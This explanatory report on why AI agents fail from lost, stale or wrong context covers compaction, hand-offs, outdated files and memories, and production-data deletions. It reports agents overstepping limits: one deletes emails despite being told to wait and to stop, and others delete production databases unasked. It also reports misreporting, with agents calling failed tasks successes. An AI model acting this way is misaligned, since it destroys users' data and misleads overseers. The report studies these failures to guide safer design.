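Losing a rule can also do damage outside a benchmark. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. This is her own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent it several messages telling it to stop.

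In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar situation 100 times with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context.

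In wider tests, the summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept an average of only 17 percent of the constraints. These tests were harder than the real coding sessions, where the figure was 81 percent. The researchers mostly inserted a single unrelated instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and used smaller models to summarise it. Even when the constraints occurred naturally in bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Keeping a separate list of constraints raised retention to over 90 percent. A small model maintained the list by reading only the user's messages, and the harness attached it to each summary.

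Some harnesses restore part of what a summary loses. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that after compaction, Anthropic's coding agent reloads the project's main instruction file and up to five files it recently read or edited. A rule in the instruction file therefore survives, but a rule the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested what happens when there is no file to reload. An agent saw ten facts once, in a file that the researchers then deleted. The first summary contained none of the facts, and in one version of the test, 106 of 108 summaries contained none.

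Agents can also reread files, but a summary may make them less likely to do so. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), agents reread about four to five more files per task when the harness deleted old tool results and left a visible gap, but only about two more when it replaced the results with a summary. The paper suggests that agents treat a plausible paraphrase as sufficient and so are less likely to check the source.

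### Hand-offs between agents

An agent that takes over another agent's work usually starts from a summary too. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what gets lost. A single agent that played eight rounds with its whole history was compared with a chain of eight agents that played one round each, passing on only a note of up to 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four.

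The main problem was that each writer had seen only one round and the previous note, while some rules take several rounds to work out. The length of the notes mattered less, since the designers had stated each game's rules in 300 characters. When writers could also read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was greatest. Liu therefore recommends writing each summary from the original record instead of the last summary. These are artificial games, and a real record may be too long for the writer's context window, but the result also helps explain why rules keep disappearing over repeated compactions.

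A hand-off can mention a fact and still fail to convey what it requires. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company. The hand-off note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. In one experiment, agents that received such weakened notes chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs. When the researchers restored the full description of the obstacle, the figure fell to zero. The researchers had weakened the notes on purpose and told the receiving agent not to treat mere caveats as obstacles, so the 85.2 percent figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

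Information can also be lost unintentionally. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent asks sub-agents to write software, and each sub-agent starts a new conversation that contains only what the lead writes. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the lead had the name of a required input field but didn't pass it on. Without the correct name, `file_data`, one sub-agent tried `content`, `data` and `b64`, and the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name, which suggests that better models can avoid this mistake.

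Information can also be lost when a sub-agent reports back to the lead agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. The sub-agent did not report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling sub-agents to report such failures helped only a little.

All of these agents worked for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that represent different people or organisations and keep their files private. The researchers identified 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 runs. They relied heavily on automated labelling, and each model ran in a harness suited to it, so they claim that these failures occur but do not estimate how often.

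One type is the "silent lead", an agent that can see a list of its colleagues but never contacts the one who holds the material it needs. In one run, the lead had to draft a letter about fees with only two of the relevant documents. It based the draft on these and wrote that the commitment letter was not available. A colleague on the list had the letter, but the lead hadn't asked anyone. Whether leads asked depended mostly on the wording of the task. They tended to ask when the task named the documents a colleague held, and often didn't when they had to discover the gap themselves.

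Agents that ask for information can still fail if the answer doesn't reach whoever needs it. In a customer service task, a coordinator obtained a legal record that set conditions for a discount but never passed it to the agent responsible for the customer database. In another run, the lead agent filed a legal memo while the colleague who held the expert report was still waiting for a third agent to reply. The colleague's assessment arrived too late to use, but the run scored 0.95 out of 1 because the score covered only the finished memo.

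## Observations and instructions that are out of date

Even a complete tool result can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an agent that maintains an online shop's code reads in the settings file that the threshold for free shipping is 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent doesn't see the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no, because its context still contains the old threshold.

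The formal definition has two conditions. If oᵢ is the observation the agent got by reading resource R at step i, it is stale at a later step j when

oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In the shop, the 100 is still in the context, and a fresh read returns 50.

This definition doesn't depend on age. A week-old reading of a file is not stale if nobody has changed the file since, but a two-second-old share price may be. Some researchers do define staleness by age. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a stale observation is one from more than a set number of turns ago, which the harness hides to save room. Hiding text by age can remove a fact that is still true and keep a more recent one that is out of date.

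An observation is stale if its source has since changed, even if the change is irrelevant to the agent's task. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the shop's settings file, the agent's copy becomes stale, but the agent's answers about shipping are still correct. A stale observation causes a context failure only when the change matters to what the agent does.

### How quickly observations age

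An agent can't be sure that a source is unchanged without reading it again, but there is a simple way to estimate the odds. If a source changes at random at an average rate λ, the probability that an observation of age τ is still valid is

P = e^(−λτ)

If a source changes once every eight hours on average, a half-hour-old observation of it is current with probability e^(−0.5/8), or about 94 percent. If an agent in the middle of a long task holds 20 such observations, from sources that change independently, the probability that all of them are current is e^(−20 × 0.5/8) = e^(−1.25), or about 29 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all 20 are current, the agent would need to have read all the sources within the last two and a half minutes.

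These numbers are hypothetical. An action that depends on only two of the 20 observations has an 88 percent chance of resting on current information. Real changes also tend to happen together, since one software release can alter many files. If all 20 sources always changed at the same moment, the chance that everything is current would go back up to 94 percent, but whenever one observation was out of date, all 20 would be. Readings from physical sensors age in the same way and may already be old when they arrive.

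The formula suggests that an agent should re-read sources that change often, especially before an action that is hard to undo. To do this, the agent needs to know roughly how much time has passed, which the context doesn't show unless the harness adds timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to call a tool match poorly with people's sense of how much time has passed.

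### Repairing the context

Liu and colleagues built Concord, a system that tracks changes for the agent. The idea comes from computer hardware, where several processors can hold local copies of the same data and must keep them consistent. Concord works in three steps.

The first is registration. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the version and part the agent read, and the text's position in the context. For files, the version is a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes whenever the contents change.

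When a source changes, Concord finds every observation taken from it, including those held by other agents, and marks as invalid any that overlap with the change. If an agent read lines 1 to 80 of a file, an edit to line 300 doesn't invalidate that observation.

The last step, reconciliation, happens before the model next sees the observation. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text with the new. If it is large, Concord leaves the observation out and prompts the agent to reread the source. In the shop example, the 100 in the context would become 50.

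To test this, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered text, the test program restored the original. An agent that relied on its first reading would give an answer that contradicted the files. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

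| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Alert that a file has changed | 65% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Showing the old and new text | 90% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Concord | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three models answered every question correctly when nobody changed the files, so the errors came from the stale readings. The bare alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. Showing the agent the difference worked better but took more tokens, because the agent had to call an extra tool and could not answer until it had seen the latest changes. GLM 5.2 used about 60 percent more tokens this way than with no repair. With Concord, all three models used slightly fewer tokens than with no repair.

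The perfect score shows that these models answer correctly once the context is right, but it is much weaker evidence that a system in ordinary use could keep the context right. The researchers made every change themselves, always to a fact that mattered, and right after the agent had read it. The test covered only local files, and the agents could search and read them but had no shell (a command line) to investigate further. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. If a colleague at the shop changed the threshold in an ordinary text editor, Concord would miss it. For a database or an outside service, it would need either notifications from the source or regular checks, and regular checks can miss rapid changes.

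Concord also doesn't update the agent's own conclusions. If the agent has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its plan, correcting the file reading does not correct the plan. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a design for agent memory, includes a 100-case test of this problem. In each case, one memory supports a second, the second supports a third, and then new evidence overturns the first.

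### The gap between checking and acting

Even a fresh observation can go out of date while the model decides what to do. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer. The paper calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when it takes effect.

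Web pages often change between the moment an agent reads them and the moment it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load a moment after the rest of the page and cover the spot the agent was about to click. In another of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price is $500 when the agent checks, but it rises to $700 while the model is thinking, and the agent then buys the ticket. Items can also sell out before the agent orders them, and one-time login codes can expire before it submits them.

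The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the test and five real websites. All ten failed every case in which a price, a stock level or a code changed. Three handled layout changes because they select an element of the page, such as a particular button, while the others click a position on the screen. If the button moves, their click still reaches it. Selecting the button doesn't help with the ticket, because the button stays the same and only the price changes.

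Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and the usual remedy is to check again as late as possible. Jiang and colleagues attached a monitor that records changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the action, the harness checks this record, and if the page has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this to one agent that had failed all 14 cases and ran each case ten times. It prevented every wrong action. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because a model cannot react to a change that happens after it last observes the page.

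Re-checking shortens the gap between the last observation and the action from roughly ten seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. When changes are rare, the risk in the formula above is roughly proportional to this gap, so re-checking cuts the risk by a factor of about 77. The check takes less than 0.05 seconds per step.

The monitor causes false alarms because it reacts to many changes unrelated to the action, such as a new advertisement in a corner. On a busy page, it may therefore stop an agent that was doing the right thing. The test also counted how many wrong actions the monitor prevented, not how many tasks the agent completed, and the monitor doesn't help an agent that is too slow to use a one-time code. Attaching a condition to the action would be more precise, so that the browser presses "buy" only if the price is still $500. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers offer this,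 but current ones don't.

Su and colleagues try to be more selective with NightWatch, a system that uses a small vision model to watch the screen continuously. It interrupts the main model's reasoning when something like a dialog box appears, and cancels an action if its target has disappeared. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it raised the success rate of the larger of two agents from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, or about two more tasks. On 100 desktop tasks, success stayed about the same (68.0 percent against 66.3), though the agent spent a third less time on everything other than reasoning. Stale observations therefore seem to matter a good deal for prices and bookings, and much less for ordinary work on a desktop where little changes.

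### Instructions that outlive the code

Documents usually go out of date over weeks or months. Many projects have an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that coding agents read at the start of every session. It might list the test commands, folder layout and coding conventions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an automated check of 356 public repositories that flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23 percent of them. It also describes an example from Supabase, a company that makes database software. Supabase's programmers moved their dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but an instruction file listed version 18 for another 13 days.

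Concord would not catch this. The agent's copy matches the file, so the observation is not stale in Liu's sense. The file itself no longer matches the code, and detecting that requires comparing the two. The same problem affects site profiles, the written records of a computing cluster's rules and settings.

Agents that can see both an instruction file and the existing code often follow the wrong one when the two conflict. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages to the screen instead of writing them to a log. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent.

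Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the outdated file in 86.2 percent of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, models also rank an old description of the code above the code itself. To test this, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence when it conflicts with the file. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4 percent, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

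The agents' behaviour is easier to defend than it looks from these figures. A line such as "use print for messages" could be a leftover, or it could be a new policy that the team hasn't yet applied to the old code. An agent can't tell from the two texts alone which is older. The study included only projects where the file was the outdated one, so the added sentence was always right. If a team were halfway through changing its conventions, the same sentence would make agents keep writing code in the old style. The repository's change history would often show which came first, and Claude Code tends to report the conflict, which at least lets a person decide.

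An outdated command or folder name is easier to recover from, because it tends to produce an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects in 732 runs. One line, from the instruction file of the code analysis tool pyflow, told agents to run the tests in `tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026. Agents given the old line used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. They still nearly always fixed the bug, but the detour added roughly two tool calls to each Claude Sonnet 5.5 run, making these runs about a third longer than those with a corrected line.

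The error was also easy to miss. The testing program found no tests to run, but the agents often passed its output through `tail`, a command that shows only the last few lines, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old line, its first check of the fix tested nothing. An agent that stopped there would have reported that the fix had been verified.

No agent in the study corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would take the same detour. Deleting the outdated line helped less than correcting it, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and used as many calls as before. Whether an outdated line mattered depended on the task. Agents followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two-thirds of runs, but never used an outdated location that their tasks didn't require.

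Agents can also give people advice based on outdated documents. In March 2026, Amazon responded to press reports about outages of its shopping website by confirming that, in one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a version of the statement in which Amazon calls the tool an agent. Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

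Other accounts give AI a larger role. Roytburg, citing the *Financial Times*, describes four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage. He also describes an internal document, prepared by Amazon staff for a meeting, that at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents. That reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon has not said which incident involved the wiki or what the page got wrong, so it is unclear how much damage the outdated page did. The case still shows that having a person carry out the action is not a sufficient check, since the engineer evidently didn't spot the error either.

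### Saved memories

Many agents save facts about their users and past work for later sessions. A saved fact can become invalid without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then suggests a cycling route is relying on an outdated fact.

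Their benchmark has 400 scenarios of this kind, embedded in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Each comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes it does ("since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one is an ordinary request, such as a plan for the week's commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2 percent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent. The table shows Gemini's results, separating cases where the new information concerns the same fact, such as a new address, from those where it concerns a related one, such as the leg.

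| Question | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |

Gemini could usually tell that a fact was out of date when asked, but it was much worse at saying so when the user's question assumed the fact was still true. Dedicated memory systems mostly did no better. LightMem, for example, retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99 percent of those wrongly. It kept both the old and new memories without marking the old one as replaced.

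Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which old memories to retire when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, but it reached only 32 and 43 percent on ordinary requests, which are closest to normal use. These scores come from the team's own benchmark, and some of its scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user has moved, though a careful person might first ask whether the user was on holiday.

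Simple changes of fact also cause errors. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Suppose an agent's memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry that he plays for TotalEnergies. A search that ranks entries by similarity to the question can put either one first, and in the tests it put an outdated entry first for 53 percent of questions. Sorting the top results by date put the current entry first for 92.5 percent. But the results usually still included the old entry, and one of the two models that read them did worse than with the unsorted results.

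Deleting the old entry avoids this, provided the system can tell that two entries are about the same fact. One method that searched for a person's full name returned the current fact first in 97.2 percent of cases when every entry repeated the name. When later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9 percent. Better name matching recovered much of the loss. A system can instead keep the old entry and mark it as invalid, which makes a mistaken match easier to undo.

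### Tools that have changed

An agent's knowledge of how to use its tools can also go out of date when the tools change. Some of this knowledge comes from training, so it doesn't cover changes made after the date of the training data. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies in which models used outdated functions in their code and struggled to write for a particular version of a library. The paper's own experiments concern what an agent learns while working.

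In one example, an agent schedules a meeting through a calendar service and lists the participants in a field named `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`. On the next request, the agent receives an updated tool description that lists `guests`, but it writes `attendees` again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unrecognized field, and saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that everything is arranged. An agent without the earlier experience follows the updated description and uses `guests`.

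Xu and colleagues ran more than 12,000 such episodes with six models. In some, the meaning of a number had changed and the documentation gave only its range, for instance that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is urgent. Agents with no experience then succeeded in 63 percent of tasks, those with experience from the current version in 100 percent, and those with experience from the previous version in 23 percent. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and those with outdated experience in 26 to 49 percent. The agents described 347 of the 348 failures in this second group as successes.

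Agents with no experience also relied on assumptions, presumably from training. When the documentation didn't say how the service numbered the months, these agents were right every time if January was month 1, but only 40 percent of the time if it was month 0.

The failures happened mainly because experienced agents stopped looking things up. At most 6 percent of their runs included a search of the documentation before the first change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Skipping the search makes sense while tools stay the same, because it saves time and gives better results where the documentation is incomplete. But an agent cannot tell from its own record that the tools have changed.

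The tests made the changes as hard to notice as possible, since the services accepted outdated requests without returning an error. Some real services do the same. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four of five working services ignored a field they didn't recognise. Four of the six models tested were also light versions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but stronger models make similar mistakes. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which changes some commands mid-task, Claude Sonnet 5 tried commands that no longer worked an average of 2.33 times per task, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Giving the agents a memory reduced these attempts for Gemini but increased them for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

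Telling agents that the service had been updated barely helped in Xu's experiments. Telling them to read the documentation worked only if the instruction was right next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agents read the saved meeting back after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. When the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included one such check, the agents repeated the check along with the old call, and most of the harm disappeared.

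## Wrong assumptions about the state of a live system

An agent rarely stops because a fact is missing. A tool call needs definite arguments, such as a folder name or a database address, so when the context doesn't contain a fact, the model tends to assume whatever is usual. These assumptions are usually right, since most folders are ordinary folders and most commands that print no error have worked. An agent that doubted all of them would get little done, but on a live system a single wrong assumption can lead it to delete a company's data.

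Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server by moving old reports to a backup disk, and runs this made-up command:

```
cp -r reports /mnt/backup 2>/dev/null; rm -r reports
```

The first half copies the folder and discards any error messages. The second half deletes the original, and because of the semicolon it runs whether or not the copy worked. If the backup disk is full, the agent sees no error and some or all of the reports are lost. Replacing the semicolon with `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeds, would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if nobody had attached the backup disk that day. `/mnt/backup` is then an ordinary folder on the server itself, so the copy succeeds and the agent reports that the files are safely backed up, although they are still only on the server and no space has been freed.

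A similar default can be disastrous when a deletion command contains an unset variable, a problem measured at Harvard. An agent working in staging may also take the risk of assuming that the tokens and addresses it finds there lead only to staging. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use a service, and it usually doesn't show what it permits. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings file pointed at production.

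### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Much of what is known comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web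 domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The details of the task, the mismatch and the file depend on his account, because his post reproduces the deletion command and the agent's later explanation but not the log of the run.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The agent sent the request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service commands. The API carried out the request immediately, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The API offered no way to undo the deletion, whereas Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours if a person had deleted the volume through its website.

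The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane says Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, and he quotes Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. That would explain how Railway could recover the data. In the meantime, PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

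Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, and Financial Express reports that Crane confirmed it. Computing also describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, customers were already working from the old backup.

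It is still unclear what the agent got wrong. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Staging and production may have shared one volume without anything in the context showing this, which would make the context incomplete by the definitions used for the restart example. Or the agent may have had the production volume's ID in its context and mistaken it for the staging one, which would make the context misunderstood.

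### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as a confession "on the record, in writing". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) concludes from the reply that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong.

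The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it from its context, which by then included the deletion and a question from the owner of the lost data. It has no separate memory of why it chose the command, so its explanation is a plausible reading of the log, similar to what another model or a person might give. The agent could well have apologized for guessing even if it had instead misread an ID or relied on a faulty listing. A reader of The Daily WTF, a site about software mishaps, commented that the confession proves little except that language models can write convincing confessions.

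Parts of the reply can still be useful. The log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, so an investigator could check those statements. The statement about broken rules is more doubtful. The rule the agent quotes forbids destructive *git* commands (git is the program that keeps a project's change history) unless the user asks for them. The deletion was a request to Railway and didn't involve git. It clearly went against the purpose of the rule, but the agent's later reading of the rule is broader than the wording requires, and the reply can't show what effect the rule had before the deletion.

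A better way to find the cause would be to restart the agent many times from the step just before the deletion, changing one thing in the context. If it stopped deleting the volume once the context included "this volume belongs to production", missing information would be a likely cause. If it still deleted the volume, the cause would be something else.

### The Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club

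What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterwards, though it may not reflect the real cause either. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production systems behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community that Alexey Grigorev founded. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* quotes what the agent wrote beforehand.

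Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that sets up servers, databases and networks from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, called a state file, and uses it to determine what to create, change or delete. Grigorev decided to add a second website to the same setup. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

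Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again. When he saw the long list of new resources, he asked the agent about it and cancelled the run. He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer for the agent to use for comparison. Instead, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and deleting them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform had created the duplicates, but it had also created the course platform, which the state file now listed. The command deleted the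 database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that left the software unable to tell what was safe to delete. This is roughly right but omits an important step, because the missing record caused only the duplicates. The agent deleted the platform after the record was restored. If the record had stayed on the old computer, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Supplying a missing fact can therefore do harm if the agent is in the middle of a task that relied on that fact being missing.

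Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

*Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, rests on thinner evidence, as its source is one developer's Reddit post. It gives the date as 28 July 2026. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma.

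The name suggests a harmless comparison, but some comparisons need a shadow database, a scratch copy in which Prisma rebuilds the structure from the project's saved history. Madden, who writes for Prisma's maker, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, published on a Russian security site, that this reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the saved history was out of date and didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

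Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the address was production's and assuming that Prisma would only read from it. In that case, the agent was wrong about the tool, and a clearer label on the database would not have helped. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer, azarapersi, reports running the same command with a production address and losing every table.

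### Folders that point elsewhere

The September 2026 case also comes from a single Reddit post, which had already been deleted when TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives a fuller account. A developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy, and it began by deleting the old copy.

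The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to other folders. These pointed to the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a deletion script that was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but Windows treats those as a different type of pointer from junctions. The script therefore followed the junctions and deleted live files. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files. The developer had wanted to delete 7,332 of them, and the other 48,218 were live.

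The losses included the project's local git history. A list of 7,221 file paths survived, but not the files' contents. An unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes a similar loss with another company's agent, Codex. The user says it wiped about 240 gigabytes after he redirected folders such as Downloads to a different drive.

The agent in the junction case evidently anticipated pointers, since its script guarded against them, but it assumed there was only one kind. The table compares this case with the other three. The assumptions are inferred from what the agents did, and the checks are suggestions.

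| Case | Apparent assumption | Actual state | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume affects only staging | The volume held production data | Look up which environments use the volume |
| DataTalks.Club | `terraform destroy` removes only the duplicates | The state file listed the course platform | List what the command would delete |
| Opus 5 | Prisma can safely use this address | Prisma wipes the database at that address | Compare the address with production's |
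| Junctions | A script that skips symbolic links stays in the test copy | Junctions led to the live files | Count the files the script would delete |

### When a check is worth its cost

All four checks are quick compared with the time it took to repair the damage. If p is the probability that an assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of checking, a check that reliably catches the error pays when

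p × L > c

If a deletion has a 2 percent chance of causing a 30-hour outage, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 hours, or 36 minutes. A one-minute look-up would be worthwhile even if it caught only half of such errors. If it caught all of them, it would take more time than it saved only when the chance of an error was below 1 in 1,800, or about 0.06 percent. This comparison understates the case for checking, because an outage affects every customer, while the look-up delays one task.

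The same formula shows why an agent shouldn't check everything. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of opening the wrong file, and the mistake wastes two minutes, the expected loss is 2.4 seconds. Over 200 such steps, one-minute checks would add more than three hours to the task and save at most eight minutes.

The loss also depends on whether someone can undo the action. If Railway's API had already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and restoring one took ten minutes, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 36 minutes to 12 seconds. The one-minute look-up would no longer be worth it, as long as somebody noticed the deletion within the 48 hours.

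An agent can use this formula only if it estimates p, which requires recognising that it is making an assumption. If the agent takes it for granted that a volume belongs to staging, it in effect sets p to zero, so the expected loss is zero however large L is. In the Terraform case, the agent had the information to explain the long list of new resources. When Grigorev asked, it correctly answered that Terraform had no record of the existing systems, but it had already begun creating them again without mentioning this.

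Telling an agent not to guess has the same weakness, because the agent can follow that instruction only if it notices that it is guessing. The PocketOS agent's reply puts a rule against guessing in quotation marks, so its instructions may well have included one.

It is safer to require a check for certain types of action, such as every deletion, whether or not the agent has doubts. The check should also not depend on the assumption it is meant to test. The junction script tested for symbolic links, so it could only catch the kind of pointer the agent had thought of. Counting the files due for deletion would have worked for any kind of pointer, because the count would have been far above 7,332.

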